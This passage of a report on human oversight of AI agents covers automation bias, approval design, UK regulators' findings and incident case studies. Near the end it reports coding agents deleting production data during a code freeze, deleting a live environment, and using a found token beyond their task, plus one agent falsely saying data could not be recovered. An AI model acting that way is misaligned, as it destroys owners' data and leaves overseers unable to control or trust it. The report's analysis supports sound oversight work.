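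The effect may be harmful in medicine. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* reports that breast cancer screening misses around 20% to 30% of cancers, and suggests that rarity might explain about half of the misses. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of searches in a phone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. For comparison, it puts the cancer rate in mammography at about 0.5%, and says that one sign of possible cancer appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases.

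In the payment example, about one in 15 cases in the escalation queue is bad, but only about 0.06% of unflagged payments are, which is close to the lowest of these rates. The low-prevalence effect should therefore be weaker in the queue than in a random sample of unflagged payments. The earlier calculation used a catch rate of 80% for the person reading that sample, which is probably too high.

Reading a log differs from searching an image because a reviewer mostly compares facts and often doesn't know what the error will look like. Neither of the agent experiments varied how often the agent was wrong, so they can't show how much the rarity of errors affects log readers. Half of the answers in one experiment and two-thirds of the programs in the other were faulty. If rarity affects log readers much as it affects people searching images, people would catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary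 work than they did in these experiments, though a professional's knowledge and sense of responsibility could raise that share.

### Shorter and narrower approval requests

Singapore's framework recommends short, clear approval requests, but a short request can leave users as uninformed as a long one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects, an omission that also misled the text-only evaluators described earlier.

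Another approach is to narrow what a click permits. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) compared ordinary permission requests with ones where "always allow" applied only within a boundary, such as one folder or email addresses at one company. The 16 participants chose a lasting permission 3.5 times as often when it was limited this way. Only three said they read requests carefully, and 13 used "always allow" just to make requests go away. Narrower permissions therefore limit the damage from a careless click even if people don't read more carefully.

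A company can also reduce the number of requests by having people approve a whole plan, an approach described in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). In the web-agent studies, participants often accepted wrong answers because the overall process looked sensible. This suggests a weakness in approving plans, which contain only the process.

The requests in Yan's simulated day were about as clear as they could be, each describing one action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount involved. Participants who decided on every action still approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. For example, 30 of 34 let the agent telephone the airport, and 12 of 34 let it permanently delete an old timesheet. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

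Some of these people may have been happy to let the agent decide. But the group that set rules in advance had also said what an agent should never do. When the agent later asked them for permission to do one of those things, they approved 24 of the 56 requests. They may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own files, because they had nothing real to lose.

### Training and a second reviewer

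Skitka tested several remedies in the same flight simulator, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Each automated instruction came with or without the word "Verify". Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second person reduced either kind of error, and telling students that they must verify didn't help significantly. The training about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, so the best-trained group still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. The training had no effect on omission errors.

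Mondaq's legal commentary describes memos telling people to "review carefully" as theatre. Skitka's results largely support that view, with a partial exception for training that explains specific errors. The experiment lasted one session, so it doesn't show whether the benefit of training would persist through months of routine approvals.

The results for pairs are weaker evidence about a bank's second reviewer. Both students watched the same screen at the same time, and one of them also had arithmetic problems to solve. A bank could instead ask the second reviewer to decide alone, using the original documents and without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

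### Planted errors

A company can add fake errors to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends this, along with a break, a change of task or retraining for reviewers who miss the errors. If the bank planted five bad payments a day for 20 working days and its reviewers caught 60 of the 100, their catch rate for such errors would be about 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%. At three minutes per payment, the test would take 15 minutes of review time a day. The bank would have to block planted payments from going out even if a reviewer approved them.

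Planted errors might also make reviewers more attentive, because errors become less rare. In visual-search experiments, adding known targets and giving people feedback after each one reduced the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets that rarely appear. The benefit was greatest for the kind of target added most often. If a bank plants only duplicate invoices, its reviewers may therefore get better at spotting duplicates but not at spotting invoices for services that were never provided.

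After the first round of the coding experiment, participants learned how their programs had performed. In the second round, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they were better at recognising a defect. Practice may explain some or all of the improvement, because the experiment had no comparison group without feedback.

### Recommended remedies without trial results

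Several other remedies are plausible, but the sources that recommend them give no results from people who oversee agents.

Mondaq recommends random deep reviews outside the normal queue. Reviewers can't predict which outputs will get a closer look, but whoever reads the traces has to stay alert through many good traces.

Rotation moves reviewers between tasks, or between doing a job with and without AI. It should interrupt long runs of approvals and help people keep their skills. It could also assign people to processes they don't know, which would weaken their reviews if knowledge of the work matters as much as it seemed to in the coding experiment. The wholesaler could avoid this by rotating people within the accounts department and having each person process some invoices by hand.

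*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. For a payment, the reviewer might enter the amount and the purchase order from the invoice, and only then see what the agent proposed. This resembles COSO's example of a manager who redoes the match. Recording a decision first takes longer than clicking "approve", so the company would probably have to reserve it for large payments or a sample.

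### What an override rate can detect

Singapore's framework treats a low override rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a decline in overrides. It compared the earlier and later reviews of each of 400 developers who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public software projects. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of the developers' reviews.

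The developers may have become less careful. They didn't become more lenient in general, because approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. But the agents may have improved, which would make more approvals and fewer comments reasonable. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, so they couldn't rule this out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approvals can come from habit, tiredness or pressure to keep working, even if trust hasn't grown.

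A change in the override rate is therefore a good reason to investigate, and planting errors is a practical way to do so. If approvals rise while reviewers keep catching the planted errors, the agent has probably improved. If reviewers catch fewer of them, they may be checking less carefully.

### Whether oversight weakens the people who do it

The remedies so far depend on a company being able to keep its reviewers competent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by researchers at Hugging Face and Data & Society, argues that reviewers become less competent as they oversee current systems ("oversight degrades the overseer").

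The paper argues that people who hand work to an agent get less practice at the judgement they need to review it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar problem an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. According to the paper, out-of-practice reviewers then fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or a passed test. If developers train agents on people's approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever tired reviewers accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make errors even harder for those reviewers to find.

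The experiments support the claim about shortcuts. Participants trusted sensible plans and successful checks, and many missed the errors behind them. Evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. It comes mainly from other uses of automation and AI, including an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The agent experiments were too short to detect such a loss. The paper describes the training loop as a possible mechanism but gives no case where it has happened.

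The paper also responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. The improvement in the second round of the coding experiment gives the objection some support, at least where people find out what they missed. Another objection is that better displays and logs will solve the problem. The paper accepts that they are necessary but says that explanations can also create misplaced trust, as the redesigned web-agent display seems to have done.

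The opposing view is that companies shouldn't ask people to judge individual actions. In TechRadar, the Extreme Networks executive argues that approval becomes a ritual once an agent has proved reliable. He thinks people should mainly evaluate outcomes, check that the agent stayed within its boundaries, and give feedback that improves the agent. He works for a technology vendor, and his opinion piece includes no test of this approach.

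Some experimental results support him. In the second web-agent study, participants found errors at the highest rate with the specification display, which concentrated on the outcome. Yan's participants also let through many unwanted actions even when they judged every action. But outcomes can look right when they aren't. A program that passes its checks looks like a good outcome to most people, and participants left 61% of the silent defects in such programs.

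Limits on an agent work only if someone sets them firmly. Every time the agent in Yan's experiment tried to read private information, it was going beyond its task, so a rule that it could never read such information would have stopped all of these actions without blocking any useful work. Only 10 of 35 participants chose that rule, while 23 chose to have the agent ask them each time. But the participants were members of the public who had a few minutes to choose their rules. A bank's specialists could test a rule on past payments before relying on it, so the experiment is weak evidence against limits that professionals set.

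The two positions overlap a good deal in practice. The August paper also recommends limiting what an agent may do without approval, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need it. The executive accepts that people should sometimes review individual actions and the reasoning behind them. The two differ mainly on how often a person should look at a single action. The experiments suggest that this should depend on what the person can find out by looking. For example, the wholesaler's telephone call to a supplier produces evidence that didn't come from the agent, which even a careful reading of the agent's summary can't do.

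## Field studies, surveys and supervisors' findings on working deployments

People who oversee agents at work have deadlines and can damage real systems, while the volunteers in the experiments had little to lose. Researchers have interviewed developers who oversee agents and analysed records of how people use them. UK regulators have reviewed how financial firms use AI, and several organisations have run surveys. This evidence is closer to ordinary work than the experiments, but none of it measures what share of bad actions each layer caught.

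### How experienced developers oversee coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents in their jobs. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. The researchers chose heavy users because they expected anyone less experienced to find the same work harder.

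The developers did at least four kinds of oversight work. The examples in the last column apply each kind to the wholesaler's accounts agent.

| Oversight work | When it happens | Example for the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Before the person gives the agent a task | Set which supplier records the agent may open |
| Co-planning | Before the agent carries out the task | Agree how it will match a batch of invoices to orders |
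| Real-time monitoring | While the agent works | Watch the matches appear and stop the agent if one looks wrong |
| Post hoc review | After the agent finishes | Compare the prepared payments with the invoices |

Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that earlier research mostly describes oversight as reacting to an agent or checking its output, whereas half of the work in the table comes before the agent acts. A company that counts only approvals and reviews will therefore underestimate how much time its staff spend on oversight. It may also overlook a good way to improve oversight, since an hour spent on permissions can affect every later task.

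The developers found code written by agents difficult to review and had developed shortcuts, such as treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is risky, since every silent defect in the coding experiment had passed the automated checks.

The same shortcut would be expensive for the bank, because every payment in its reviewer's queue has already passed the guardrail. If the reviewer approved every payment that satisfied the fixed rules, the 14 bad payments that the evaluator escalates each day would go out along with the 6 it misses. The daily total of bad payments sent would rise from 8.8 to 20, as many as the guardrail would let through by itself, although the control matrix would still list three layers.

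Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that the developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. That can be sensible for someone with several projects and good tests. They also cite field observations and a survey by Huang and colleagues, which suggest that experienced developers repeatedly steer an agent and edit its work because they consider its first attempts unreliable.

Interviews can uncover shortcuts that nobody has written down, but they can't show how common a shortcut is or how many errors it lets through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers hadn't intended this, but confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part. The other five described similar experiences, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, people may not remember every time they approved something without reading it, and may not want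 to tell a colleague about the times they do remember.

### How long agents run before a person steps in

*Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan and colleagues (2025), draws on a survey of 306 people who work on agents and 20 case studies based on interviews. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work.

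An agent that stops after ten steps has less time to build on a mistake, which matters because errors in the failed runs described earlier often began long before anyone could see the failure. But an agent that can make payments can do harm within ten steps. The trace in which the wholesaler paid the same invoice twice had only seven entries, and the money was sent at the sixth. A limit on steps would therefore have to be combined with a rule about which actions need approval.

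The figure for evaluation means that most teams learned how well their agents worked mainly by having people judge the results. Human judgment avoids some of the blind spots that a model shares with the model it grades, but any defects people miss will make the agent look better than it is.

Both percentages are based on practitioners' reports from 2025. They describe how teams set up their systems but do not show whether the person who intervened after ten steps read anything or changed the result. They may also be out of date for coding agents, which now work for much longer on their own.

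### Approval and interruption as users gain experience

Usage records do not rely on people's memory. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people used Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.

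Anthropic interprets the two changes as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In the developers' terms, real-time monitoring replaces some approvals, so a drop in approvals doesn't prove that people have stopped overseeing the agent.

Other explanations are possible, however. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which would need more interruptions even if people paid no more attention. People who trusted the agent from the start may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions. And a user might interrupt to add a detail they forgot rather than to correct an error.

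The larger gap is that the data don't show whether users intervened when they should have. If users interrupt 9 turns in 100, the records don't show how many of the other 91 contained a mistake, or whether the interruptions came before the damage. An approval given after careful reading also leaves the same entry as one given by reflex. To fill the gap, somebody would need to check a sample of turns, including those in which the user did nothing.

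These figures date from before auto mode became the default and gave a classifier many of the decisions that users had made themselves. They show how people behaved when they chose between approving everything and approving almost nothing, so they may not describe current users well.

### What the UK regulator found in financial firms

Supervisors can ask firms for documents that researchers would not receive. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published *AI in financial services* (2026), a review of good and poor practice, on 19 October. The review draws on supervision and on programmes in which firms test AI with the regulator. It contains 20 brief case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA also ran an online survey in spring 2026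 asking firms what was working and what was difficult. The review covers AI in general, including agents, and creates no new rules.

The FCA doubts that adding a person to a process is enough to resolve the risk. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the regulator's warning that manual review can falsely reassure firms while the underlying fault in the model or its governance remains. Oversight can also become a formality in which nobody seriously challenges the AI. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that a firm relying on people to prevent bad outcomes should consider changing the model or how the firm uses it.

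Repeated identical corrections are a reason to change the agent. Suppose the wholesaler's accounts agent misreads one supplier's new invoice layout, and a clerk corrects the amount twenty times a month. The clerk is doing a good job, and the override rate looks healthy by Singapore's measure. But the wholesaler is relying on the clerk to catch errors from a fault it could fix, and it will pay the wrong amount the first time the clerk is distracted.

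#### Controls that arrive after the agent

Some firms put AI tools into use before deciding who would govern them, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. When risks appeared, these firms had no clear route for escalating a problem or challenging a decision, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Some firms also lacked a formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which led to gaps in their documentation and made their systems harder to audit.

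A firm can appoint an accountable manager later, but it can't recover evidence it never recorded. If the wholesaler runs its agent for six months without recording who approved each change of bank account, a new policy will help only with future changes. An auditor checking whether anybody telephoned the supplier in March will have to rely on the clerk's memory.

The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports another kind of delay, in which firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. By contrast, one firm had an independent ethics panel review proposed uses before deployment. Such a panel can stop a bad idea early, and its independence addresses the concern that the team running the agent may also control every check on it. But the panel reviews proposed uses, so the firm still needs other controls for the agent's individual actions.

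The FCA also encourages firms to keep inventories of their agents. The other controls depend on these inventories. Nobody will review the log of an agent that the risk team doesn't know exists, and a checkpoint like the one in Singapore's SAFR design needs a register entry to compare each agent with.

#### One example of escalation

In one example of good practice, a firm kept a live list of signs that a customer might be vulnerable, which it could add to as it learned of new ones. Its chatbot used the list to flag customers who might need help from a human adviser. People defined the risk, software looked for it and a person dealt with the customer.

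The arrangement has the same weakness as the bank's evaluator, because an adviser can help only the customers the chatbot flags. The FCA separately warns against relying too much on language models to spot vulnerability without suitable testing and safeguards. A firm could have people read a sample of unflagged conversations to look for customers the chatbot should have flagged.

#### How far the review's evidence reaches

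The review is better evidence of poor practice than the companies' own accounts in Singapore's framework, because the FCA saw problems that firms would probably not have made public. But the FCA chose its examples to illustrate points, and phrases such as "some firms" leave the number of firms unclear. The firms in its testing programmes had also chosen to work with the regulator, so they may be more careful than average.

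A supervisor may also find it easier to spot missing paperwork than a weak check. An inspector can establish in an afternoon that a firm has no escalation route, but measuring what share of errors a reviewer catches would require a test with known errors, as described in the last section.

### The FCA's expectations for agents

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published in late November 2026, sets out the regulator's expectations for companies that plan to develop or use agents in financial services. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that responsibility stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the system or bought it. The FCA expects firms to be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and what controls those risks need in real time and under stress.

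The mention of stress matters for human review. The bank in the payment example would have to show that its reviewers can cope at the end of the month, when the queue doubles, as well as on an ordinary day. It would also have to explain what happens to payments still in the queue at closing time.

Firms should also prepare for customers' own agents. A bank has to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. Singapore's planned "Know Your Agent" protocol also deals with agents' identity and authority.

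These expectations are too recent for there to be evidence of how firms respond. They also let firms choose which layer of control to use. A bank could use fixed limits, an evaluator or advance approval, provided it can explain why the control suits the risk.

### What UK firms say their agents do

The most detailed survey of agents in finance is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), conducted jointly with the FCA and published on 26 October. It had responses from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies, of which 105 completed the full survey, which asked about agents. Neither regulator sells governance tools, but they supervise the firms that answered, and a firm may not want to tell its regulator that it barely monitors its AI.

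DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the share of firms that reported each kind of agent. A firm could report more than one kind.

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, where certain actions need human approval | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

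The bottom row represents about two firms. In the most common arrangement, the agent recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. This is a safeguard only if the person notices bad recommendations, which people in the experiments often failed to do.

About twice as many firms reported agents that act within predefined rules as reported agents that need approval for certain actions. This is consistent with the preference for fixed limits in Singapore's framework. The survey categories may overlap, though, since a firm whose agent follows fixed rules could still have people approve the agent's largest transactions.

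Payment agents like the one in the bank example are rare. No more than 9% of firms used agents to start payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to in the following year. Productivity and coding agents were the most common types. 16% of firms used agents for automated communication with customers, and 34% would do so if firms carried out their plans. Because few firms have handed irreversible financial actions to an agent, the high adoption figure is weak evidence of how well controls work on those actions.

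#### Policies and later checks

Firms reported more controls before launch than after. In the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% had a central governance or model-risk forum, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Human approval and review before deployment were also widespread. But only around half of firms reported each of three later checks: ongoing monitoring, testing for data leaks and periodic review.

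The gap is large enough to suggest that many firms put more effort into approving a system than into checking how it behaves afterwards. It does not show that half of UK financial firms leave their agents unmonitored. The questions covered AI systems in general, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes the earlier controls as controls on data risk. A firm might also check an agent's payments through its ordinary payment monitoring and not count this as monitoring AI.

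Bought systems pose a particular problem because fewer firms relied on deep technical understanding for them (24%) than for systems they had built (77%). For the most important third-party systems, 81% of firms relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material.

Even an honest vendor can't know how well its evaluator will work behind the bank's guardrail, where the catch rate may be much lower than in the vendor's tests. The bank needs its own test to find out whether the product is failing, even if the contract entitles it to compensation for a failure.

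#### Who is in the percentages

The survey counted firms, which differ greatly in how much AI they use. The ten largest users ran 43% of all the reported AI systems and 62% of the highly material ones. The percentages don't show how well those ten monitor their systems, so most important systems could be well monitored even though half of the firms are not doing it, or poorly monitored even though half are.

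The results also describe only the firms that took part, as Legal 500 notes. Overall AI use rose from 75% of respondents in 2024 to 86% in 2026, but part of the rise may come from changes in the respondents and questions. Firms that answer long regulatory surveys may have larger compliance teams than those that don't, so controls across the sector could be weaker on average than the survey suggests.

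### Surveys that define autonomy or maturity loosely

A June 2026 Cloud Security Alliance report found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. About 58% of the firms therefore had agents with some autonomy, whereas only 2% in the UK survey reported broad autonomy.

Much of the gap may come from the word "autonomy", which can describe both an agent that files invoices by itself under fixed rules and one that may spend money as it sees fit. The UK figure is at least 46% if it includes agents that act within predefined rules. The surveys also covered different firms, so the remaining gap doesn't show that their practices differ. The Alliance runs a certification scheme based on its AI Controls Matrix, which gives it an interest in showing that companies need controls.

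Deloitte's 2025 survey has a similar problem with "maturity". Of its 3,235 respondents, 21% reported mature governance of agents. This is compatible with 94% of UK financial firms having AI policies, because a company can have a policy and still consider its governance immature. Deloitte advises companies on AI governance and may gain clients if companies conclude that they are behind. The figure could still be accurate, but a respondent's opinion of maturity is weak evidence about what happens when an agent proposes a bad payment.

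A university has less to gain from such a result. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* says that four in five firms in its global survey use AI at some level, with a large gap between early experiments and use across an institution. The four-in-five share is close to the UK figure for AI use and supports the view that adoption is widespread, but adoption figures don't show whether oversight works.

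### Whether people do the work assigned to them

The Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that the rise of agents had challenged the idea of having a "human-in-the-loop", and that several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of whole systems. Participants spoke on condition that their comments would not be attributed to them, so they may have been franker than firms are in public.

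A year later, only about half of the firms in the UK survey reported the kind of ongoing monitoring the survey covered. A company that plans to replace some human approval with monitoring needs to have the monitoring in place before it reduces approval.

The evidence from developers and supervisors suggests that actual oversight can be either weaker or stronger than assigned oversight. Developers with a duty to review code sometimes accepted the test results instead, and the FCA warned that human review can turn into box-ticking. Experienced Claude Code users, however, approved fewer individual actions but interrupted more often, so some of them may have been doing useful work that a count of approvals would miss.

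None of these sources compares a company's written control matrix with what its staff did, but a company could do this itself. For example, the wholesaler could check its records for the last 100 payments above €10,000, all of which its matrix assigns to a human reviewer. The records might show the following.

| Check | Invented result, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A person approved the payment before it went out | 97 |
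| The approver opened the invoice | 61 |
| A second person, working from the original documents, finds that the payment was correct | 96 |

The fixed rule failed to hold three payments that had no advance approval, so the wholesaler should check whether payments can reach the payment system by another route. Only 61 invoices were opened, which suggests that many approvals rested on the agent's summary. An opened invoice may not have been read, but approving a payment without opening the invoice clearly breaks a procedure that requires checking it.

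The four incorrect payments are the most important result, and neither an approval log nor a survey would identify them. The wholesaler could find out what the approver saw each time and whether a different display, rule or reviewer would have helped. The error rate is uncertain because only 100 payments were checked, and the second person may also have missed some errors. The wholesaler would still learn more about its human layer from this exercise than from the entry in its matrix.

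Regulators may soon receive some of this information. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. A near-miss can be very informative if the firm reports which layer caught the error. If a telephone call stops a fraudulent change of bank account that the guardrail and the evaluator both allowed, the firm learns about two weak layers without losing money. But firms can report only the near-misses they notice, and a defect that no layer catches will go unreported until somebody discovers the damage.

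## Incidents in which assigned controls failed

Surveys show which controls companies say they have, and detailed incident reports can help explain why a control didn't stop a particular action. Most of the well-documented cases involve coding agents, though a few reports from October 2026 come from retail and personal finance.

In some incidents the control was missing, and in others it failed. A payment limit, for example, failed only if the wholesaler had set one and a larger payment went out anyway. It also matters whether the agent made a mistake or people gave it more access than its job required. An accounts agent may confuse two suppliers by mistake, but it can delete their records only if somebody gave it permission. Often both happened, and the people who describe an incident usually have an interest in stressing one of them.

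### Replit's coding agent

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was running a 12-day experiment with the coding agent of the software company Replit, according to NDTV. The agent was doing development work for him but could also change the production database, which holds live data.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". No software enforced that directive or kept the agent's development work away from the production database.

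The agent deleted the production data during the freeze. Lemkin posted screenshots of its messages on 18 July. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible".

Much of the public record consists of the agent's messages, in which it admitted breaking explicit instructions and said it had "panicked". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that, when prompted, it rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. His posts in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* show that he tried anyway and the rollback worked. Agents' accounts of their own work are often unreliable, and this one could have persuaded him to give up on data he could still recover.

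The agent made a serious mistake, but Replit had given it access that development work doesn't need. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve rollback and add a "planning-only" mode, according to Fortune (2025). The separation and the new mode are fixed limits. The addition of the mode also suggests that Lemkin's freeze had been only an instruction, with no setting to enforce it. These reports were published within days of the incident, too early to show whether the changes worked.

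### Amazon's Kiro agent

In December 2025 engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, let the company's Kiro coding agent change Cost Explorer, a live system that customers use to track their cloud spending. Kiro normally needs approval from two people before it makes changes. But it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, and a human error had made these wider than expected, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*.

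Four people told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the system was down for 13 hours. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem. The public learned of the outage two months later, when the newspaper reported it.

In *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, Amazon disputes the explanation and blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. It says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. The statement includes no log, so outsiders can't tell whether Kiro skipped the two signatures or whether its permissions meant that none were required.

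Critics reply that the broad access was a choice. The flyingpenguin blog post *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage* cites the newspaper's report that AWS treated AI tools as extensions of their operators, with the same permissions. If so, the system normally allowed this access. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention, and that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

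The two sides also disagree about which part of Amazon a second reported outage affected. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, a spokesperson then said the event had taken place elsewhere in the company.

As Amazon says, a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but few engineers would delete a live system to fix a cost-tracking tool. The role's permissions made the deletion possible but don't explain why Kiro chose it. The sign-off existed but failed, people had granted too much permission, and the agent used that permission badly.

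Amazon says it added numerous safeguards, but it names only mandatory peer review for production access. The value of that review depends on what the human reviewer has to decide. A reviewer can tell whether a role is broader than the job requires by reading the role, but approving a stream of individual commands puts the reviewer in the conditions in which people in the experiments let many errors through. A narrower role for Kiro would have blocked the deletion even if a reviewer had approved it.

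### Advice from an outdated wiki

Three months later, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week. In one, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours, and more than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to Fortune (2026).

In a second public statement, Amazon says that none of the week's incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon doesn't say which incident it was.

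By this account the AI tool only gave advice, so it was up to the engineer to keep bad advice from reaching the live system. The engineer accepted it, much as students in the flight simulator followed wrong instructions from an automated aid. Amazon says its systems also let the mistake have a "broader impact than it should have", so a second control was too weak. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports a similar case at Meta in March 2026, in which an engineer blindly followed an agent's advice and caused a breach. In the UK survey of financial firms, agents that support decisions were the most common kind, so this type of failure may matter more to those firms than a runaway deletion.

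*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document for a meeting about the outages first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Amazon may have removed it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing, and the deletion alone doesn't show which. A tamper-evident log of the agent's actions wouldn't help, because the deletion changed the company's analysis of the incidents.

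Amazon and press reports also disagree about what the company changed after the outages. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* repeats the Financial Times's report that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's permission for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. But NDTV, citing documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day safety reset for about 335 systems that directly affect customers, with "controlled friction" for changes to them. Amazon's denial and the documents could both be accurate if the extra checks apply to every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI.

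In its statement, Amazon said only that it "addressed the issue" and updated its internal guidance. Guidance is a weak fix because it works only if engineers read and follow it. Correcting the wiki would remove one source of bad advice. Limiting how far any single change can spread would also protect the site from mistakes unrelated to AI.

### PocketOS's production database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the result the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

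PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent, and Cursor had its own safeguards. But the agent could read files on the developer's machine, and one of them contained a token for Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The token worked like a password and gave access to everything in the account.

The agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. It used the token to send the request straight to Railway's API. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Crane couldn't find a backup less than three months old. Rental companies lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some couldn't find records for customers who had arrived to collect a car, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

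When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. That may be true, but the agent wrote it after the deletion, so the request it sent is better evidence. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab on Railway's blog, reproduces the request, a single authenticated command to delete one volume. Railway's API treated it like a command from an ordinary deployment script. The command doesn't mention the staging task, so a reviewer who saw only the command couldn't have recognised the mistake.

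Crane blames both suppliers, Cursor and Railway. In Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, he says that Cursor's safeguards and his own project rules "failed simultaneously", and that Railway's failures were arguably worse because they were built into its design. Railway asked for no confirmation, even for production data. Some people on social media criticised Crane.

Railway accepts part of this. Its dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway also offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that its process didn't make the right choice obvious. The deletion made Railway's separate offsite backups appear unavailable, but the company recovered the data using its own systems.

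The agent made a mistake, but people had also left a token with far too much power where the agent could find it. Written rules were in place but failed. The dashboard had a delay that the API lacked, a gap that resembles the forgotten endpoint that lets an agent bypass a gateway.

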